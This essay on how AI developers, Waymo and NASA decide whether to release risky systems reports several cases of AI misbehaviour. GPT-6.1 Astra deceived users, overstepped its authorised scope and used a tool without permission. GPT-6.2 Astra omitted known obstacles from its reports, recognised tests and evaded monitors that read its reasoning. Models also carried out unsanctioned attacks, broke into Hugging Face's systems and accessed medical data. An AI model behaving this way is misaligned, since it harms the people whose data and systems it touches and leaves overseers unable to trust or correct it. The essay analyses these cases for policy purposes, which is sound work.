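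### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

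| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Apply security controls, and have safeguards against misuse before outside release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out novel attacks from a general instruction | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

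The levels describe capability. OpenAI judges separately whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no number for what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

The framework puts the burden of proof for safeguards on those who want to release the model, because OpenAI's internal advisers must be confident in the safeguards before they recommend deployment. The burden is less clear for capability, because OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a capability level through "holistic judgment" and has no general rule for inconclusive results. OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities.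 This is sensible, but it makes a capability much easier to confirm than to rule out. In several uncertain cases, OpenAI has presumed that the model had reached the higher level.

In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It therefore needed High-level safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. Readers of later accounts could miss that the designation was a precaution. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), for example, reports that the model "did indeed rate 'high'", which could suggest that tests had established the rating.

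The same Axios article describes how OpenAI's presumption about cybersecurity developed. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The earlier scores showed rapid improvement at hacking exercises, but OpenAI had to presume that the new model could do comparable things to real, defended targets. The designation triggered the safeguards the framework requires at that level.

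The same question arose with GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, where the consequences for OpenAI were much greater. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reported that internal tests indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By 18 August, it was describing "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). This is a stronger claim, since a company may be unable to rule out a capability simply because it has not tested for it. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

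OpenAI acted well before the September designation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Doubt about Astra was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved. The pause therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI would have given up because of an unproven capability alone.

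The framework was also not ready for this case. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level.

### The costs of caution

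Presuming that a system is dangerous can itself do harm. Douglas makes this point about dioxins, where a false alarm leads to needless regulation, and says it would not be plausible to care about only one kind of error. The cybersecurity skills that worry OpenAI also help people protect vulnerable systems, so a safeguard that blocks attackers may also block defenders. One developer's caution may also achieve little if a less careful competitor releases a similar model. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if it confirms such a release, but the company must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

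The longer the hospital waits for more evidence, the more benefit it loses. Suppose it takes three months to run the 900 extra cases that would bring the total to 1,500. The hospital would discharge 10,000 patients in that time and lose 10,000 units of benefit. If p is at its upper bound of 0.05% and L is 5,000, waiting prevents five serious errors and 25,000 units of harm, for a net gain of 15,000. If p is at its expected value of about 0.017%, waiting prevents fewer than two errors, and the hospital loses about 1,700 units overall. Many boards would accept that loss to guard against the higher error rate, but two years of waiting would be harder to defend.

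These figures assume that patients are safe while the hospital waits, which may be false. If pharmacists who write the instructions by hand let serious errors reach 0.04% of patients, the assistant adds only 0.01 percentage points at its upper bound. With L at 5,000, the added loss is 0.5 units per discharge, and the rule now favours release. Measuring how often the current system fails can therefore remove the case for waiting.

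Supporters of precaution can accept all of this and reply that one kind of mistake is often worse than the other. A hospital that waits too long can start using the assistant next month, but it cannot undo a patient's death. The difference is greater still for harms on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer where a mistake would be severe and irreversible and the delay is short, but a weaker one where the developer can correct the mistake. The forum post on OpenAI's framework argues that misuse of a model running on the company's own servers is relatively low-stakes, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could withdraw the model. Withdrawal would not work for a model whose files anyone can download, or for an attack that does its damage within hours.

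The reply also doesn't justify every precaution equally. "We cannot rule it out" is better support for presuming that a model is High, which obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, than for presuming that it is Critical, which can stop development. In either case, the developer should say what evidence would lift the presumption. The hospital could promise to release the assistant if the next 900 cases are clean. OpenAI could less easily make such a promise about capability, because it treats its test results as lower bounds. It can more realistically try to show that its safeguards work even if the model is as capable as it fears.

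## How release decisions are made

The hypothetical hospital's decision rule requires a single probability of harm, but many systems can fail in too many ways for anyone to calculate one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, makes its decisions without that number. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), published by Waymo, describes in unusual detail how the company approves new driving software for cars with nobody ready to take the wheel.

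According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company carries out a safety review before releasing a safety-relevant software update, expanding into a new area or introducing a new vehicle. Reviewers decide whether the deployment would be free of "unreasonable risk", which is how the industry and its regulators currently define safety. The definition doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable, so Waymo has to set its own targets.

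### The twelve criteria

Some of Waymo's twelve criteria concern how the car drives. Others concern how thoroughly people have looked for problems and dealt with them.

| Criterion | Type | What reviewers consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance testing | Driving | How the car responds when another road user creates a danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Driving | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
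| Impeded progress | Driving | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or slows traffic |
| Rules of the road | Driving | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Driving | How the car performs where serious injury is likely |
| System safety | Process | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the fixes |
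| Verification and validation | Process | Whether the software has passed the checks attached to each requirement |
| Risk management | Process | Whether staff resolve the larger remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Process | Whether staff monitor cars in service and can suspend them |
| Cybersecurity | Process | How easily an attacker could get in, and what could follow |
| Conservative severity estimates | Process | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |

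Favarò and colleagues give the first four as examples of process criteria. The last two seem to belong with them because both depend on a procedure for assessing and dealing with flaws. Process criteria are useful because a car can do well in testing if nobody tested the situation in which it fails. But a team can also complete every analysis it planned even if it planned the wrong ones.

Waymo tests collision avoidance by running its software through scenarios in which someone else causes the danger, such as a driver who runs a red light. It compares the software's performance with a benchmark. One benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, which is a demanding standard because real drivers get tired and look at their phones. In each scenario, Waymo compares the software with the benchmark on whether there is a collision and how badly it would injure someone.

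Waymo then grades the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum passing score. Suppose the software beat the benchmark in 12 scenarios out of 100, did worse in five and matched it in the rest. A simple tally would be plus seven, and the group might pass even though an attentive human would have done better in five scenarios. Waymo limits this problem by grading encounters with other vehicles separately from encounters with pedestrians or cyclists.

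For predicted collision risk, Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity, because scenario tests don't show how often each danger comes up on real roads. It compares these estimates with a human rate, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Waymo can't rely on driving alone for the estimates, because the software would change long before the fleet had driven enough miles. If human drivers had a certain kind of severe crash once in 100 million miles, then by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it did better.

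Waymo makes up for missing data with near misses and simulations of how events could have turned out differently. The resulting estimate depends on the assumption that the simulations resemble real traffic. Reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference from the human rate and whether the new release does worse than earlier ones.

Waymo's risk management covers gaps between what the car should do and what staff expect it to do. Staff use a risk matrix to rate each gap for likelihood and severity. If a risk is still above "very low" after engineers have reduced it, it becomes an "escalated issue". Someone must review and approve the issue, and staff must resolve it by a deadline. Waymo ties its risk levels to collision rates, so "very low" corresponds to a specific rate, which the company doesn't publish.

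Using the matrix to decide which risks need attention avoids some of the problems with ranking risks by score, but it doesn't protect against many small risks adding up. If "very low" meant less than one collision in 100 million miles, 200 risks just under that level could together produce almost two collisions per million miles. Each risk would pass when assessed with the matrix, and only an overall estimate, such as predicted collision risk, could reveal the problem.

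### Why Waymo does not calculate a total

Favarò and colleagues say that combining risks from such different sources into a fully quantitative total is "not currently achievable". The table suggests several reasons. Waymo counts collisions per million miles but tracks safety analyses by the percentage of work completed, and no obvious formula converts one into the other. The criteria also overlap, so a near miss with a cyclist could count under three of them. Some methods are mature, while others still rely on people sorting events by hand.

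In the high severity assessment, Waymo's reviewers look at how often they are still discovering new situations that could cause serious injury. Frequent discoveries suggest that many such situations remain unknown, but they don't yield a probability that the car will crash in one of them.

Waymo sets a target for each criterion, and people then make a qualitative judgment of the overall risk from all the results. It sets or reconfirms the targets before each review cycle, which makes it harder to lower one quietly after a disappointing result. Missing one target seldom leads Waymo to find the risk unreasonable. Meeting all of them is not enough for release, because separate reviews check whether staff can run the expanded service and handle incidents.

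None of the twelve criteria formally outranks the others. Yet Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can block an entire release or restrict a service that is already running, and that both have happened. Both statements can be true because one crash can expose a kind of failure that nobody had tested for, making good results on all twelve criteria much less reassuring. But this leaves the decision-makers considerable freedom, and an outsider can't predict which missed target or event would stop a release.

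### From report to approval

Each method has an owner who runs it, proposes targets and reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board, which has already approved the targets, then makes the decision and is accountable for it.

Test owners are likely to know their tests' weaknesses best, but they may overrate methods they helped build. Board members see all the results but understand each test less well. Waymo has the owners present their reports in person and lets senior leaders question the technical experts directly. A separate team writes the company's safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These arrangements make it harder for one enthusiastic team to push a release through, though all these people work for Waymo.

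The Board also decides how the release will happen. The invented hospital could set similar conditions for its assistant.

| Condition | What Waymo's Board can set | An equivalent in the invented hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | Whether the cars may drive in denser fog, for example | No patients with failing kidneys |
| Phased rollout | How quickly the release spreads through the fleet and to each city | One ward first |
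| Mileage | The maximum distance the fleet may drive | 4,000 discharges in the first year |
| Distribution | How much of that distance each city gets | Fewer discharges from wards with complicated cases |

The distribution of weather conditions matters because the same rule can have different effects in different places. Waymo may approve its software for a certain range of rainfall, but one city can get much more rain in that range than another, or have less predictable weather.

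A cap on use limits the total harm. At the upper bound of 0.05%, the invented hospital would expect two serious errors to reach patients in 4,000 discharges, compared with 20 in 40,000. But each patient still faces the same risk, so a cap can't justify using a system that is too dangerous for an individual patient.

Starting small also gives people a chance to find problems, but an early period without serious errors is only weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true rate were at the upper bound, the invented hospital would still have about a 61% chance of completing its first 1,000 discharges without a serious error reaching a patient. At the expected rate of about 0.017%, the chance would be 84%. The hospital would learn more by counting the errors that pharmacists catch, just as Waymo can learn from near misses without waiting for crashes.

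Favarò and colleagues publish no target values, so readers can't tell how demanding the process is. A company with lax targets could use the same twelve criteria and three tiers. The authors all work for Waymo, and they don't describe any actual release decisions, including any in which a single event blocked a release. They warn that the criteria are not sufficient without the supporting staff, tools and safety practices. The cars' crash record after release can be used to check Waymo's predictions, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

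### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI has a similar chain, except that one person makes the final decision. Under its April 2025 framework, staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses the remaining risk and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then approves or rejects the recommendation and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

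The advisory group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by withholding a recommendation. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means an unwelcome recommendation takes effect only if the leadership accepts it or the board steps in.

The roles may be changing, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews between research, internal use and public release. It says decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The new wording could reflect a weaker role for the group, or it could just be a loose summary.

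### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short in staying within its scope and authorization, and in how it reported its work to users.

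*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its limits to complete a task. In one case, it tried to use a tool or service without permission, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope, and Astra 6.1 partly reversed that improvement.

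Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The invented hospital could face the same trade-off if a patient's medication list was unreadable. A lazy assistant would leave the whole page blank, while an overly persistent one might open the family doctor's records without permission to copy the list.

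Test results alone may not settle which version of an AI agent to release. Suppose a cautious version finishes 700 of 1,000 tasks and oversteps its permissions twice, while a persistent version finishes 800 and oversteps ten times. The persistent version finishes 100 more tasks but oversteps eight more times, so it is the better choice only if one overstep does less harm than the benefit of 12.5 finished tasks. More testing would make the counts more precise, but it couldn't determine how much harm users should accept in return for finished work. The answer also depends on where people use the agent, because an overstep in a folder of test files is much less serious than one in a hospital's records.

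Misleading reports make each overstep more harmful. A pharmacist who knows that the assistant opened the family doctor's records can check the list and report the breach. If the assistant claims it read the list from the patient's own papers, nobody knows there is anything to correct. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendencies to overstep and to misreport were therefore worse together than either would have been alone.

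Even counting oversteps takes judgment, because users rarely spell out everything an agent may do. A month later, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, around faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should work out what people intend and value rather than just follow instructions literally. Testers applying this standard have to decide what the user would have wanted, and they could reasonably disagree.

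OpenAI had not required perfect behavior from the model already on the market. Jackson notes that on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. That result is compatible with OpenAI's own, because a model may respect limits in one set of tests and break them in another. OpenAI warned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

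### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at nearly two months. According to the new model's system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might report that it had finished checking some software but not mention two checks it couldn't run.

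One of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was how that model reported its work. This model's reports had omissions, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI may have judged the omissions less serious than GPT-6.1's deception, or tolerable in a model that stayed within scope. It may also have lowered its standard. Jain had spoken of an "extremely high bar" but gave no figure. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores and a pass mark to tell which explanation is right.

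Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with tighter default limits on cybersecurity help, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Before expanding internal use, OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI said it was investigating why the omissions had increased.

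Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to widen access over the following weeks. This resembles Waymo's phased rollout, but the number of users is a poorer measure of exposure than miles driven, because one careless or dishonest customer with a powerful hacking tool could do more damage than thousands of ordinary users.

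Release conditions help only if they work on the model being released. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when someone was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behavior in tests is therefore less reassuring, and monitoring, one of the safeguards meant to make up for that, is weaker. Thezvi sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix the evasion. He accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the model's reasoning and its actions, but he doesn't expect this to last.

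### Who should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. The company has a strong financial incentive to offer the best model, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Competitors may be less careful. Jackson also argues that OpenAI has been slow to disclose incidents and seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

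Others think the decision belongs with the companies. CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, wants AI companies to manage any safety risks themselves and says the warnings are "becoming a panic". Opponents also argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. A more practical argument is that the developer has the test records and the people who understand them. A government office without comparable staff might approve whatever the company recommends, or delay useful models because it can't interpret the results.

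In September, OpenAI gave up a release shortly before its annual developer event, which is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine release decisions. But one cautious decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the losses were larger, or what a rival would do in its place.

A reader replied to Jackson that whoever creates a model must be the one to decide not to release it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a government review could leave the company free to hold a model back and still take away its power to release one on its own.

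A second veto can stop more dangerous models, but it can also stop more safe ones. Suppose a company stops 80% of dangerous models, and an outside reviewer would stop half of those it misses. The share of dangerous models released falls from 20% to 10%. But if the company and the reviewer each wrongly stop 10% of safe models, independently of each other, together they stop 19% of safe models. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer relies on the company's own tests, because both are then likely to miss the same dangers.

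Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for external evaluation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed the idea. Outside evaluators could report weaknesses that a company would rather overlook, and publishing their results would make it harder to release a model against the evidence. The company would still decide how much risk to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to it. OpenAI also has a governance framework that explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU, though explaining a decision to a regulator is different from needing its permission.

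Waymo's paper suggests another way to divide the work. It predicts that industry and regulators will agree on minimum benchmarks once they have settled what to measure. A public body could then set the limit on acceptable risk, and the company's experts would judge whether a particular system met it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, a public body would have decided how many oversteps were tolerable before OpenAI counted them. Someone outside the company would still need to check the count, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret the model's permissions generously.

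## When a fixed rule should replace expert judgment

A developer that wants to release a model would have less room to interpret results generously if the decision followed a *mechanical rule*. Such a rule turns given inputs into a conclusion with no discretion, such as "any serious error in the 600 test cases stops the release". The best argument for mechanical rules is that a simple formula usually predicts at least as well as experts do, even when the experts are honest.

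### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same information about a person. A clinician reads the file and forms an impression, while a statistician puts the facts into a formula or a table of past results. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well in training. In all but one, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians.

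Four decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) drew on 136 studies and reached the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, was a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well.

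When a formula and an expert perform equally well, the formula is still the better choice because it costs little to use, gives the same answer to the same facts every time and lets outsiders check its working. Experts tend to be better at collecting information than at combining it. A pharmacist may notice that a patient seems confused, which no formula would pick up, but she may give that observation great weight on Monday and very little on Friday. Even a crude formula can work. Robyn Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that simply adding up the relevant factors with equal weights could often beat expert judgment.

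Meehl recognised an exception, now known as the broken leg. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But experts think they have found such exceptions too often. Every case has something unusual about it, and people remember the times when their hunch was right. They also seldom find out what would have happened if they had followed the formula.

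Overriding a yes-or-no formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses ten of its answers. If she picks the ten at random, she will correct about two mistakes and spoil about eight right answers, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 74%. To break even, she has to pick ten answers of which five are wrong, although only a fifth of the formula's answers are wrong overall. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that tested job applicants and found that managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires.

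### What a new AI system lacks

The people who built these formulas had many similar cases with known outcomes. A parole board can look up what thousands of earlier prisoners did after release. An AI developer has a handful of earlier models, each different from the last, and no record of the worst harms to fit a formula to. Weighting the factors equally doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to choose the factors, and only outcomes could confirm that the choice was good.

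Experts also learn from outcomes, and an adviser who has never seen a model cause a catastrophe has had no chance to test her sense of danger. Meehl's evidence doesn't show whether a rule or an expert would make better decisions about such risks.

His evidence applies more directly to smaller decisions. The invented hospital decides only once whether to release its assistant, but it handles 40,000 drafts a year and might want a second pharmacist to read the riskiest ones. The drafts are similar to one another, and the pharmacists' corrections provide outcomes for testing a rule. If pharmacists catch 90% of the 66 serious errors a year, the hospital would have about 59 known errors to learn from after the first year. A formula based on the number of drugs and the patient's kidney function might well choose which drafts need a second reading better than a tired pharmacist would by instinct.

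### A gauge that decides

Factories have used mechanical rules for a long time. To check a drilled hole that should measure 50 mm, plus or minus 0.01 mm, an inspector can use a plug gauge, a metal bar with one end made to the smallest allowed diameter and the other to the largest. The hole passes if the "go" end fits and the "no-go" end doesn't. Because the test requires no judgment, an apprentice will get the same answer as a master.

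The gauge works because the hole's diameter is well defined, so two people with the same gauge will agree on whether it fits. Engineers also know how a wrong diameter causes failure, since a shaft will jam in a hole that is too narrow and rattle in one that is too wide. Finally, the manufacturing process is stable. The gauge checks only the diameter, so if the factory switched to a more brittle steel, a hole could pass and the part could still crack. A pass is reassuring only while everything else stays as it was when engineers tested the design.

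Manufacturers traditionally use these gauges only for dimensions that are not critical, and for processes whose normal variation is small compared with the tolerance. Few parts then fall near the limit, and a wrong call does little damage. The gauge still depends on judgment, because someone had to choose 0.01 mm, but they could choose it calmly when there was no particular part to save or customer waiting.

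| Condition | Plug gauge | "Any serious error in 600 cases stops the release" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-defined property | Diameter | Pharmacists may disagree about borderline drafts |
| Known link to failure | The shaft jams or rattles | Depends on how many errors pharmacists catch |
| Stable process | Same drill, same steel | The supplier may update the assistant |

The hospital can address each of these problems by defining "serious" in writing, measuring the catch rate with planted errors and repeating the test after every update. The rule would then have known error rates, which nobody can calculate for a board that discusses until it agrees. An assistant that makes one serious error in 10,000 drafts would fail about 6% of the time, and one that makes a serious error in every 200 would pass about 5% of the time.

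Even so, the rule works better for stopping a release than for approving one. A serious error in testing is a good reason to stop and investigate, whatever else is true. If testing finds no serious errors, a person still has to consider whether the 600 cases resembled real patients. Waymo's preset targets, by contrast, inform the decision without settling it either way.

### The night before the Challenger launch

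The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, which was sealed by two rubber O-rings. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between two metal parts, but it also bent the parts apart, so the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Cold made this harder because it stiffened the rubber. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

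Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed the key figures from the official investigation. The number of colder flights in the table follows from the total of 24 earlier launches.

| Air temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61°F (16°C) or above | 21 | 4 |
| Below 61°F | 3 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the three coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 2,024, or about 1.7%. That is strong evidence but not proof, partly because the investigators could choose the 61°F dividing line after seeing the data. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any flight before it.

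The pattern is easy to miss without the undamaged flights. The official report includes two plots. The first shows only the flights with damage, which occurred at both ends of the temperature range. The second adds the flights without damage, all of which were in warmer weather.

The 1986 Rogers Commission report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident describes the evening of 27 January 1986. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, more soot had passed the first ring than on any other.

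NASA's booster managers objected that another flight had leaked soot at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. They asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

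Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launch.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that the company recommended launching because it had found the temperature data inconclusive. That reasoning makes sense only if the burden of proof is on those who want to wait. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but the evening before the launch, its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that they could never have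 proved it, because five of the six joints held even on the morning of the launch.

### Whether a temperature limit would have helped

Gene Thomas, the launch director for Challenger, had not heard about Thiokol's objections. He told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if the written launch criteria had included a 53°F limit, but the criteria did not mention the temperature of the booster joints. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, close to the joint that failed. The team did not report the reading because no criterion covered surface temperatures.

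But NASA already had rules, and they didn't stop the launch. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, the agency put a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials with overall authority for the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Conditions that night did breach a different criterion, for weather in the area where ships recover the boosters, but it was only advisory, and the shuttle program manager decided to go ahead.

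A third rule failed because people read it differently. The booster was supposed to operate between 40°F and 90°F. McDonald thought this range applied to every part, while Mulloy thought it applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald objected that so much fuel would barely cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. A temperature limit is ambiguous unless it specifies which part to measure.

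Organizations can also loosen fixed limits over time. At first, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Rogers Commission. Managers might have lowered a 53°F limit in the same way after a few successful flights at 50°F.

The 53°F limit was open to question. It was the lowest temperature in Thiokol's experience, and nobody had shown that the joint was safe at 53°F and unsafe at 52°F. All three flights below 61°F had come back with damage, so the limit would have permitted flights that were already risky. Mulloy's question about whether the shuttle needed 53°F to fly was fair, but he was wrong to treat the lack of a good answer as a reason to launch at half that temperature.

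A crude limit would still have been worth having, because a needless stop would only have delayed the launch, while an unsafe launch could kill seven people. Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, and Mulloy's worst case was a delay until April. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, even a quite inaccurate rule can do more good than harm. But people tend to discuss Challenger because it ended in disaster, and we can't tell from this case how many safe launches the same rule would have stopped over the years.

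The limit would have had to be hard to waive. The Rogers Commission found that nothing required all levels of management to consider waivers. If Mulloy had needed a signature from Thomas, the launch director, Thomas would have learned about the O-rings before the launch, even if the limit was eventually waived.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Mulloy's complaint about new criteria on the eve of a launch is an argument for setting them earlier. *Precommitment* means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to be under pressure when making them. Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, was an attempt at this. It required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability, and to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

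On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that relies on overall assessments of risk, and dropped the pledge to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

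The first of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Slower studies don't settle the question either, because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Unlike with the plug gauge, the property being tested is poorly defined, its link to harm is uncertain and the process keeps changing. That same month, the company had relied on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold.

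The second reason was a political climate that favours competition over regulation. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its top level of security against state-backed theft as "currently not possible". A company that pledged to pause until it reached that level could be paused for years while its competitors continued.

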